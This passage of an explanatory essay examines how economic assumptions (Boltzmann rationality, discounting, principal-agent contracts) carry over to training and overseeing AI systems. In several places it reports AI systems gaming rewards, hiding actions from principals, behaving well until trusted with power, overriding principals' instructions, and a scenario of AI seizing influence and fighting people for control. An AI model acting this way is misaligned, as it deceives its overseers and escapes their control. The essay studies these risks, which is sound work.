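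An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this minimum distortion. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat, on average, in head-to-head comparisons, without giving each answer a single reward. Gölz and colleagues proved that as β grows, the worst case for RLHF becomes at least about twice as bad as for Nash learning.

RLHF can do much worse when developers keep the new model close to the original, as they normally do. Suppose raters mostly compare A and B with a third answer, C, which the original model almost never gives. The fitted rewards then depend mainly on how A and B did against C, and may put A and B in the wrong order. The finished model can't switch to C without moving too far from the original, so it has to choose between A and B, which the reward model may have ranked wrongly.

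Some public leaderboards use the same formula. Chatbot Arena asks users which of two anonymous chatbots gave the better response, then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked chatbot could therefore be much less useful, on average, than a lower-ranked one.

These are worst cases, so they don't show how badly any actual chatbot or leaderboard performs. But each rater in them follows the convenient formula, so the losses don't come from raters' irrationality.

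### Separating values from mistakes

Even one person's choices are hard to interpret, because they depend on both what she wants and how well she pursues it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses the term "planner" for whatever turns her goals into actions.

Suppose a man eats cheesecake every Friday. Several explanations fit:

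- He likes cheesecake and does what he likes.
- He wants to lose weight but gives in to temptation.
- He hates cheesecake and always does the opposite of what he wants.
- He wants nothing in particular and eats cheesecake by reflex.

Watching a person for longer won't by itself reveal their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, for any behaviour and any goal, some planner turns that goal into that behaviour. An AI system that knew exactly what the person would do in every situation still couldn't rule out any goal from that knowledge alone.

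Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the goal. They argued as follows:

1. Any planner and goal that explain the man's behaviour also generate it, so describing them takes a program about as long as one that describes his behaviour, or longer.
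2. A program that describes his behaviour needs only a few extra lines to become an empty explanation, such as "he wants to do exactly what he does". Empty explanations are therefore among the simplest.
3. It also takes only a few lines to reverse both the goal and the planner. If the man likes cheesecake and does what he likes, the reversed explanation is that he hates it and does the opposite of what he wants. The two are about equally simple.

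They also argued, but did not prove, that the explanation most of us would accept is much more complex than the empty ones, because it has to describe each of his biases and its strength. But the reversed explanation alone defeats the appeal to simplicity, because an AI system that relied on simplicity would have no basis for choosing between offering the man cheesecake and hiding it from him.

People often agree when they judge each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share what they call normative assumptions, about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Boltzmann rationality is one such assumption. Since developers have to assume something about how people choose, Boltzmann rationality can't be faulted just because the data alone don't support it, but it could be faulted if it is wrong in ways that matter.

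### When the assumption is slightly wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, much as economists infer preferences from purchases. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, distinguish using it to imitate behaviour from using it to learn preferences. An engineer who wants a robot to drive like an expert doesn't need to know what the expert wanted, as long as the robot drives well, so Friedman's defence of false assumptions applies. It doesn't apply to an assistant meant to find out what its owner wants, because a false reward function would be the wrong answer, however well it predicted her past behaviour.

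For this second use, Skalse and Abate studied misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed model of behaviour and the process that produced the behaviour. Some mistakes are harmless. Suppose a woman picks tea over coffee 88% of the time. Tea is better by 2 if β is 1, and by 1 if β is 2. An observer who uses the wrong β will get every difference wrong by the same factor, but will still rank the woman's options correctly.

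A mistake about discounting can be much worse. Suppose a woman is just willing to take a course that takes up free time she values at 3,600 and will bring her 10,000 in 20 years. If she multiplies a benefit by 0.95 for each year of delay, the 10,000 is worth 3,585 to her now, so her enjoyment of the course must be worth 15. An observer who assumes 0.96 will value the benefit at 4,420. Since she is only just willing to enrol, he will conclude that she dislikes the course by 820.

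Skalse and Abate proved that any error in the assumed discount rate, however small, makes the inferred reward function badly wrong for some goals. The same is true of errors about how actions lead to results.

They also proved that even a tiny error in describing behaviour can mislead. For example, under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who picks tea over coffee 50.1% of the time prefers tea, and someone who picks it 49.9% of the time prefers coffee. Mistaking one person for the other does little harm if they hardly care which they drink. It does more harm if they care a great deal but choose carelessly, and we can't tell which is the case from their choices alone.

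These theorems allow for any goals a person might have, including very odd ones. Skalse and Abate note that an observer who could rule out some goals in advance might avoid the worst errors, provided the person's real goals weren't among those ruled out.

Skalse and Abate's longer *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists some of the ways the standard models are wrong. Most assume that people discount exponentially and are neutral about risk, and experiments contradict both assumptions. It also cites a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. So a more realistic model of people can be worth the trouble even if it is imperfect.

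### Discounting in reinforcement learning

Exponential discounting is also convenient when nobody is trying to describe a person. In reinforcement learning, a program usually maximises the sum of its future rewards, each multiplied by a fixed factor, γ, for every step of delay. A reward of 1 at every step forever is then worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 if γ is 0.95. Without discounting, rewards of 1 and 2 at every step forever would both add up to infinity, so the program couldn't compare them.

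Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, says that researchers historically adopted this approach for practical reasons, such as being able to prove precise theorems. In this respect it resembles Samuelson's discounting model. In a chess program, the discount factor γ is a design decision, and it is hard to see what would make it true or false. But the same formula can be false when researchers use it to represent what people want.

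In an example from Pitis, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three paths, and can jump down to a lower path but can't climb back up. He assigns values of 100, 0 and 50 to staying on the low, middle and high paths, and further values to several routes that switch between them. These values don't look irrational, but no model with a fixed discount factor γ and one state for each path fits them all. With γ at 0.9, a model that fits the high path and the mixed routes ranks the middle path above the low one.

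He then asked how a rational agent should discount future rewards. His seven axioms include the independence and continuity axioms of expected utility, a requirement that the agent not change its plans just because time has passed, and a mild form of impatience. They allow a fixed discount factor γ, but they also allow one that varies with the agent's situation and actions. The factor can even exceed 1, which gives later rewards more weight than earlier ones, as long as the agent discounts the future in the long run.

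Pitis did find a partial defence of the fixed rate. For any preferences that satisfy his axioms, there is a model with a fixed γ that gives the best plan its true value, although it may give worse plans the wrong values. This is good enough for a program that only needs to find the best plan, but less reassuring for one that learns from people, because people often follow plans that aren't the best.

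Researchers are still developing alternatives. *AdaGamma* (2026) lets the discount factor depend on the agent's situation, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) combines more general discounting with sensitivity to risk.

### Tractability or coherence?

In the discussion of *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, the AI safety researchers Abram Demski and David Manheim disagreed about whether coherence arguments or tractability had convinced economists to use utility functions. Manheim thought it was tractability. He accepted utility as a first approximation, but complained that many economists keep building on it and neglect better approximations, such as prospect theory, because their mathematics is hard.

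Demski's case for utility as an account of what people would value on reflection does not depend on whether Manheim is right about economists. It rests on the coherence arguments, though he admitted that he didn't fully accept them. He also doubted that any theory of how people actually choose would be accurate enough to build on. He preferred to assume very little, for example that a person can answer questions, but not that she will give the same answer twice.

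Manheim thought that an AI system would need more guidance than this. He loves his children more than he likes chocolate, but at any given moment he is more likely to be upset with his children than tired of chocolate. He wants an AI system to respect the greater preference even though it is less consistent. He argued that this requires an improved successor to prospect theory, which would explain what people get wrong so that an AI system could tell which of their inconsistencies to ignore.

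Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports Manheim here, because a system can't separate people's mistakes from their values without assuming something about how they make mistakes. But the theorem also means that psychologists couldn't derive Manheim's improved theory from behaviour alone. They would have to judge that a bad-tempered evening doesn't show what a father values. Coherence arguments don't supply that judgement either, since a man who consistently put chocolate before his children would still have coherent preferences.

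### Do the alternatives work better?

Some proposals change the formula but keep the rest of the method. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, so developers could use an ordinary classifier that predicts which answer will win. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that Bradley-Terry is a special case of a broader family of models. Such methods may fit the comparisons better, but in the example with two groups of raters, A would still win 60% of the time and the data would not show how much the minority cares about B.

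Siththaranjan and colleagues instead give each answer a range of possible scores. They tested this on data from Anthropic in which some raters had judged answers by how helpful they were and others by how harmless they were, without telling the reward model which. They then measured how often it gave a higher score to a harmful answer than to a safe one, on prompts designed to trick chatbots:

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
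|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25% | 68% |
| Range of scores, using the average | 32% | 66% |
| Range of scores, using the low end | 13% | 66% |

The improvement came from scoring each answer near the bottom of its estimated range, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly object to. Estimating the range didn't help by itself. The researchers tested only the reward models, so these figures don't show how a chatbot trained with those models would behave.

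Another approach is to give different users different answers. In the first example, a system that knew each user's group could give A to the 60% and B to the 40%. Everyone would get her favourite, and average utility would rise to 2.6.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method of this kind for overlapping groups, such as older people and coffee experts. It needs only one comparison from each person. They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, which they used to simulate comparisons. For each method, they calculated the distortion for whichever of six groups did worst, where 1 means that the group did as well as under the best single policy for it:

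| Method | Coffee ratings | Ratings of chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| New method, using groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning, same policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, training one policy for the whole population left the worst-off group further from its best policy than no training did. The ratings of chatbot answers came from a language model playing various characters, so they are weaker evidence about people. In both tests, the simulated raters always picked the option they had rated higher. Brodkey and colleagues' theorem offers no guarantee in that case, because such choices don't show how strongly anyone feels, but their method still did well, as it did when they made the choices noisier. However, the method can only help groups that the developer lists, so someone whose needs have nothing to do with her age or expertise may still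 get an answer meant for other people.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the larger change of having an AI assistant follow standards for what a good assistant does, which the people it affects would have to agree on. They think inferring a reward function from people's choices suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh everything on one scale. People's preferences are often incomplete, change over time, and depend on reasons that a single number leaves out.

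Suppose a woman keeps booking 5 a.m. flights because her employer refuses to pay for later ones. A system that learns from her bookings may infer that she likes getting up early, and book a dawn flight for her holiday. An assistant that follows the standards of a good travel agent would ask her first. But to apply those standards, it would also need some account of what people want, if only to decide which questions are worth asking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda. Finding out whether it serves users better than a reward model does would take a trial with real users.

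## Do economic models of people carry over to dealings with AI agents?

In a principal-agent model, a principal delegates a task, such as booking flights, to an agent whose interests differ from the principal's and whose work the principal can't fully observe. Economists have used such models to study employers, insurers and shareholders. Some researchers think the models also show what to expect when the agent is an AI system, but they disagree about what the models imply.

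### Where an agency rent comes from

An agency rent is what the agent receives beyond the minimum that would make the job worth taking. Suppose a landlord hires a letting agent to find a tenant. Finding one would be worth 1,000 to him. If she works hard, she has an 80% chance of finding one, but the effort costs her 100. If she doesn't work hard, her chance is 40% and she bears no cost. She has no better use for her time.

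If the landlord could watch her, he would pay her 100 to work hard and keep 700 on average. But he sees only whether a tenant turns up, and she has no savings, so he can't fine her if nobody does. He therefore offers a bonus, b, for finding a tenant. Working hard is worth at least as much to her as coasting if

0.8b − 100 ≥ 0.4b

so the bonus must be at least 250. She then receives 200 on average, which is 100 more than her effort costs, and he keeps 600. The extra 100 is her agency rent.

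The rent depends on both the poor monitoring and the lack of fines. If he could take 100 from her whenever no tenant appeared, a bonus of 150 would be enough. Her average pay would be 0.8 × 150 − 0.2 × 100, or 100, which just covers her effort.

### Are smarter agents more of a problem?

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how people might gradually lose control of society to AI systems that pursue easily measured targets and seek influence. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson (2019) took this as a claim that more capable AI agents would collect so much rent, and serve us so badly, that we would be worse off with them. He knew of no support for this claim in the economics of agency. Economists have found that delegation gets harder when agents can hide more, results are noisier or agents can coordinate, but they have not found that smarter agents are worse, other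 things being equal. Most of their models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents are usually modest.

Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers to run the kingdom. He suspects the child would do better with more capable ministers, and he thinks anyone who believes AI is different should have to explain why.

In the landlord's case, the effect of greater ability depends on whether it helps the agent when she works hard or when she coasts. If it raises her chance of finding a tenant to 90% when she works hard, the necessary bonus falls to 200, her rent falls to 80 and the landlord keeps 720. If it helps only when she coasts, so that she finds a tenant half the time without trying, the landlord has to offer 333 to make hard work worth her while. Her rent then rises to 167 and he keeps only 533.

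*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) calls these models brittle, partly because of this sensitivity. It quotes a standard textbook on contracts, which says that economists have obtained very few general results about the best contract, and that applied work usually adds more structure to get a clear answer.

Even with the agent who coasts well, the landlord doesn't lose much. *The Cost of Moral Hazard and Limited Liability in the Principal-Agent Problem*, by Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues, proves that when the principal can't fine the agent, the two together still achieve at least 1/n of the highest possible total benefit, where n is the number of effort levels open to the agent. The proof assumes a standard condition on how effort affects results. The letting agent has two effort levels, so under that condition she and the landlord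 together get at least half.

### Actions the principal hasn't thought of

That guarantee covers only the actions in the model. Suppose the letting agent can also let the flat to a gang that will strip it, which takes no effort, always earns the bonus and costs the landlord 50,000. If the landlord hasn't thought of this, he will still offer her a bonus of 250. Honest hard work leaves her with 100 on average after deducting her effort, while letting to the gang leaves her with 250. The original model gives a rent of 100 whether or not such gangs exist, so the modest figure is no evidence that they don't.

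Carlier and Davidson's main reply to Hanson on the risk of AI accidents is that the principal knows every action the agent could take in the vast majority of models, whereas people who worry about accidents expect AI systems to find harmful actions that nobody anticipated. The economist Daniel Garrett told them this would be easy to model. For example, if a principal rewards a climate-control system for cutting carbon dioxide, and overlooks a chemical reaction that would cut it and also kill everyone, she may give the system a reason to use that reaction. Garrett suggested that economists rarely study such cases because the conclusion is so immediate.

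A model is evidence against an outcome only if that outcome could have occurred in the model. Economists mostly haven't tried letting agents choose from long lists of actions, some of them unknown to the principal. If they had often done so and still found small losses, their results would support Hanson.

Economists have also rarely modelled cases like the child monarch, where the principal is less rational than the agent. Carlier and Davidson searched extensively and consulted several contract theorists, but found only two papers that do so. When economists model limited rationality, they usually limit the agent's, for example to study how firms exploit their customers' mistakes. The theorist Takuro Yamashita told them that this reflects the questions economists have asked rather than any difficulty in modelling a less rational principal.

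Agency rents may also be the wrong measure. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario does not require unusually high rents. He fears what AI systems might later do with the wealth and influence they have collected, including fighting people for control. For example, if an employee buys a gun with her wages and shoots her employer, the harm to him is enormous but is not an agency rent.

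Stuart Armstrong argued in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019) that human agents betray their principals when they can get away with it, and that Hanson's case therefore depends on institutions that can detect and punish abuses by powerful AI. Carlier and Davidson accept this for the most pessimistic scenarios, but think that people would quickly stop using AI systems if they couldn't enforce agreements with them. Their reply assumes that people would notice in time and could still manage without the systems.

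Hanson answered that he had made a claim about the burden of argument and had not called the literature strong evidence. He added that thousands of critics have complained that economic theory's conclusions are sensitive to unproven assumptions, and that one could say the same of any theory in any field. He is right about the general complaint. But the objection about unknown actions concerns one specific assumption, and the conclusion reverses without it. An assumption's effect depends on the case, just as ignoring air resistance in Friedman's vacuum formula matters for a feather but not for a ball.

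Hanson also replied that principals no doubt overlook actions in ordinary jobs too. He argued that if models that ignore this explained real cases badly, economists would have good reason to build models that allow for it, and these could be useful even if their conclusions were obvious. In the landlord's case, such a model suggests paying the agent a flat fee as a precaution, which gives her no reason to deal with the gang but also no reason to work hard.

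### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Developers usually give an AI agent a reward function instead of wages. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this function to a contract. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance, and economists accept that people can almost never write one. People can't foresee everything, thinking and drafting take time, and a court can't enforce terms about things it can't verify. Designers of reward functions face similar limits. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race.

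One result about human contracts seems to carry over well. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that rewarding work that is easy to measure can draw effort away from work that isn't. A school that pays teachers by test results may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the designers of a self-driving car should similarly reward speed less if they can't reliably reward consideration for other drivers. The argument requires only that the agent does more of what its designer rewards, which training is meant to achieve.

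The economists' remedy of selling the business to the agent is harder to apply to AI. If the letting agent had savings and didn't mind risk, she could pay the landlord 700 in advance and keep the whole 1,000 for finding a tenant. She would then work hard without anyone watching. The equivalent for an AI agent would be giving it its owner's entire utility function, but the problem arose because that function is hard to write down.

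Human contracts also work because people fill the gaps in them. Suppose a firm pays a man for each box he carries across a room, and somebody later puts a vase in his way. He walks round it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because he might have to pay for it, lose his job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded in the same way knocks the vase over. A rule against breaking things wouldn't solve this, because if the boxes contain medicine for dying patients, whoever carries them should probably ignore the vase.

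Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI agents will need some way to consult a community's norms, as the man does. A language model trained on human writing can probably explain why one should avoid the vase, but that doesn't mean it would avoid the vase when rewarded for speed.

### AI agents that supervise other AI agents

Developers also build systems in which one AI agent divides a task among others. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue that the supervising agent is a principal in the economist's sense. It can't see everything its subordinates have read or how they reached their answers, and checking everything would defeat the purpose of delegating. Experiments have also found language models pursuing goals that conflict with their instructions.

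Two kinds of misbehaviour by AI agents can be understood using standard economic categories. An agent that works against its principal now and conceals it is a case of moral hazard, or hidden action, like a letting agent who hides how little work he does. An agent that behaves well until people trust it with more power is a case of adverse selection, or hidden type, like a seller who knows his car is faulty.

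Economists have remedies for both problems. Suppose a repair costs 2,000, a good car has a 5% chance of needing one, and a bad car has a 60% chance. A warranty then costs the good car's seller 100 on average and the bad car's seller 1,200. If buyers pay 800 more for a car with a warranty, only the good car's seller gains by offering one, so buyers can tell from the warranty which car is good.

To use signalling with AI agents, a developer would need a signal that is harder for an untrustworthy agent to give than for a trustworthy one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggested the willingness to ask for human guidance, since a system whose aims differ from ours gives up more of what it wants by following that guidance. They also noted that such a system could choose to ask only when the answer made little difference to it.

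Rauba and colleagues consider the objection that people don't maximise utility, so we shouldn't assume that language models do. They reply that rationality is a deliberate simplification that makes complex behaviour tractable, and that the assumption may suit AI agents better than people because developers train agents to optimise an objective. Only the second point is some evidence that the assumption is true, though a network may not pursue the objective it was trained on.

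In 2023 Phelps and Ranson tested whether language models respond to incentives as agents in economic models do. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task in which the model's values could conflict with its principal's. Both sometimes overrode the principal. GPT-3.5 behaved differently depending on what the principal could find out, while the more capable GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to the values it had learned in training. A contract designed for an agent that misbehaves only when nobody can see would therefore have suited GPT-3.5 better. Both models are now old, so the experiment is mainly useful for its method.

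### Why relabelling isn't enough

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, advise economists against simply relabelling the people in their existing models as AI agents, even if language models often choose like textbook consumers. The evidence on language models' preferences is thin and conflicting, and may not apply to the next generation of models. Economists also cannot assume that an agent pursues the goal its developers intended. For example, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it also began giving bad advice on unrelated subjects, such as hiring an assassin to deal with a spouse.

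Small differences between people and AI agents can also become large ones in a market. Suppose 10,000 households each want 50 units of a good, and each uses a program that buys either 10 too many or 10 too few, with equal probability. If the programs err independently, total purchases will typically be within about 0.2% of what the households want. If the programs are copies that all make the same mistake at once, the total will be 20% too high or too low. Hadfield and Koh warn that prices would then stop reflecting what people want.

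Economists have found, both in simulations and among German petrol stations, that separate pricing programs can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement. One explanation is that the programs stop experimenting before they find that a lower price would be more profitable. If so, a model of perfectly rational sellers might predict the high prices correctly but lead to the wrong remedy.

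AI agents may also be able to do things that people can't, such as read each other's code. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players might get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. Someone who plays once against a stranger does better to defect. But suppose each player submits a program that can read the other's code, and both programs cooperate only with an exact copy of themselves. Both players then get 3. A player who submitted a different program instead would get at most 1, because the other program would defect.

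A court can't collect damages from an AI agent that owns nothing, so its principal can't penalise it financially. Hadfield and Koh discuss making a registered person or company responsible for each agent, or giving agents legal personhood and assets that a court could seize. The registered person might reasonably object that she couldn't foresee or control what the agent did.

### Economic models of advanced AI

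*Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (Kulveit, 2026) criticizes more broadly how economists model a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI). An economic model reduces the world to a few numbers and equations, and Kulveit argues that the hard part is deciding what to keep. Economists usually assume that people's preferences are fairly stable, that the state enforces property rights, and that one can count the participants in a market. These assumptions suit a human economy, but advanced AI might change people's preferences as easily as parents change a five-year-old's, and the same system might run as one copy or a million.

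Copying also affects the argument from comparative advantage, which some economists use to predict that people will still have paid work. Suppose a lawyer earns 200 an hour and can type a document in one hour, while a typist needs two. Each document the lawyer types costs her 200 in lost legal work, so she would pay the typist up to 100 an hour. If the lawyer's place is taken by a program whose owner can run another copy for 0.10 an hour, a document costs 0.10 to type. The typist still has a comparative advantage in typing but can charge no more than 0.05 an hour, which is too little to live on.

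The result changes again if computing power is scarce. If every available chip is already earning 200 an hour from legal work, another copy costs 200 an hour to run, and the typist can once more charge up to 100. The argument therefore depends on how fast people can build chips and power stations.

*What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) defends the view that AGI would not make human labour worthless. It addresses the common objection that engines put horses out of work even though horses must also have had some comparative advantage. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* uses the same comparison to argue that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or wages people can live on.

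Kulveit adds that if a conclusion depends on ten assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, all ten hold in only 0.6% of possible futures. This figure is only an illustration, because it treats the assumptions as independent and supposes that any single error would overturn the conclusion.

Economists' reactions were mixed. One commenter on the essay, a self-described economist, agreed with it and blamed academic publishing. The commenter wrote that reviewers dislike unfamiliar set-ups, so small changes to established models are much easier to publish. This resembles Krugman's account of how silly assumptions come to seem natural, though it is only one person's testimony.

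Another commenter asked which models reach false conclusions, and pointed out that forecasts of explosive growth don't fail just because some consumers are AIs. Kulveit named two works, including Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, which argues that Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality grows indefinitely without strong redistribution was probably wrong about the past but right about the future. The commenter thought that briefly stating that AI stays under control and institutions survive would be enough to fix the argument. Kulveit disagreed, and imagined a philanthropist who sets up an AI-run foundation to advance science and reinvest its earnings. The AI does exactly what the founder asked, but no living person receives the income.

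*Taking AGI Literally* (Cunningham 2026) shows that standard models can predict upheaval, though it was not written as a reply to Kulveit. It supposes that AI systems can do every human job and that their number doubles each year. In a Cobb-Douglas model where labour has an exponent of 2/3, doubling the workforce multiplies output by 2^(2/3), or about 1.59, even before anyone builds more machines. Actual output would still more than double within five years if potential output doubled every year and firms adopted AI so slowly that they closed only 3.5% of the gap between the two each year.

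Cunningham attributes several economists' modest forecasts to their belief that AGI is decades away, not to the equations. But his calculation concerns how much the economy produces, and doesn't address Kulveit's worry about who would own the output or whether property rights would survive.

### Checks before transferring a result

Suppose the landlord replaces his letting agent with a program and asks an economist whether the bonus of 250 still makes sense. She could check several things:

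- What can the program do? She should list the actions in the original model, add one that the landlord would not have thought of, and see whether he still comes out ahead.
- What would count as a bonus? The letting agent wants money. Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing power could play the same role for an AI, but a program may have no use for it. A program trained by reinforcement learning may respond to its score instead.
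- Who pays for the damage if it lets the flat to the gang? If a company is liable, the landlord may be better protected than he was with an agent who had no savings.
- How many copies are there? Competing programs might drive down any rent, but copies of one program may all trust the same forged reference.
- Does the result need a maximiser? As in robustness analysis, she can replace the program in her model with one that always follows its instructions, whatever the bonus, and see what changes.

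She should then test the program itself. She could give it 200 simulated flats to let, offer a reward for finding a tenant for half of them, and give it the chance to cheat on some flats in each half. If it works equally hard with and without the reward, the landlord has no reason to pay the bonus. If it cheats only when offered the reward, that is a reason to withhold the bonus. She would have to repeat the test after each update, because new training can change how the program responds, much as a new policy changes people's expectations in the Lucas critique.
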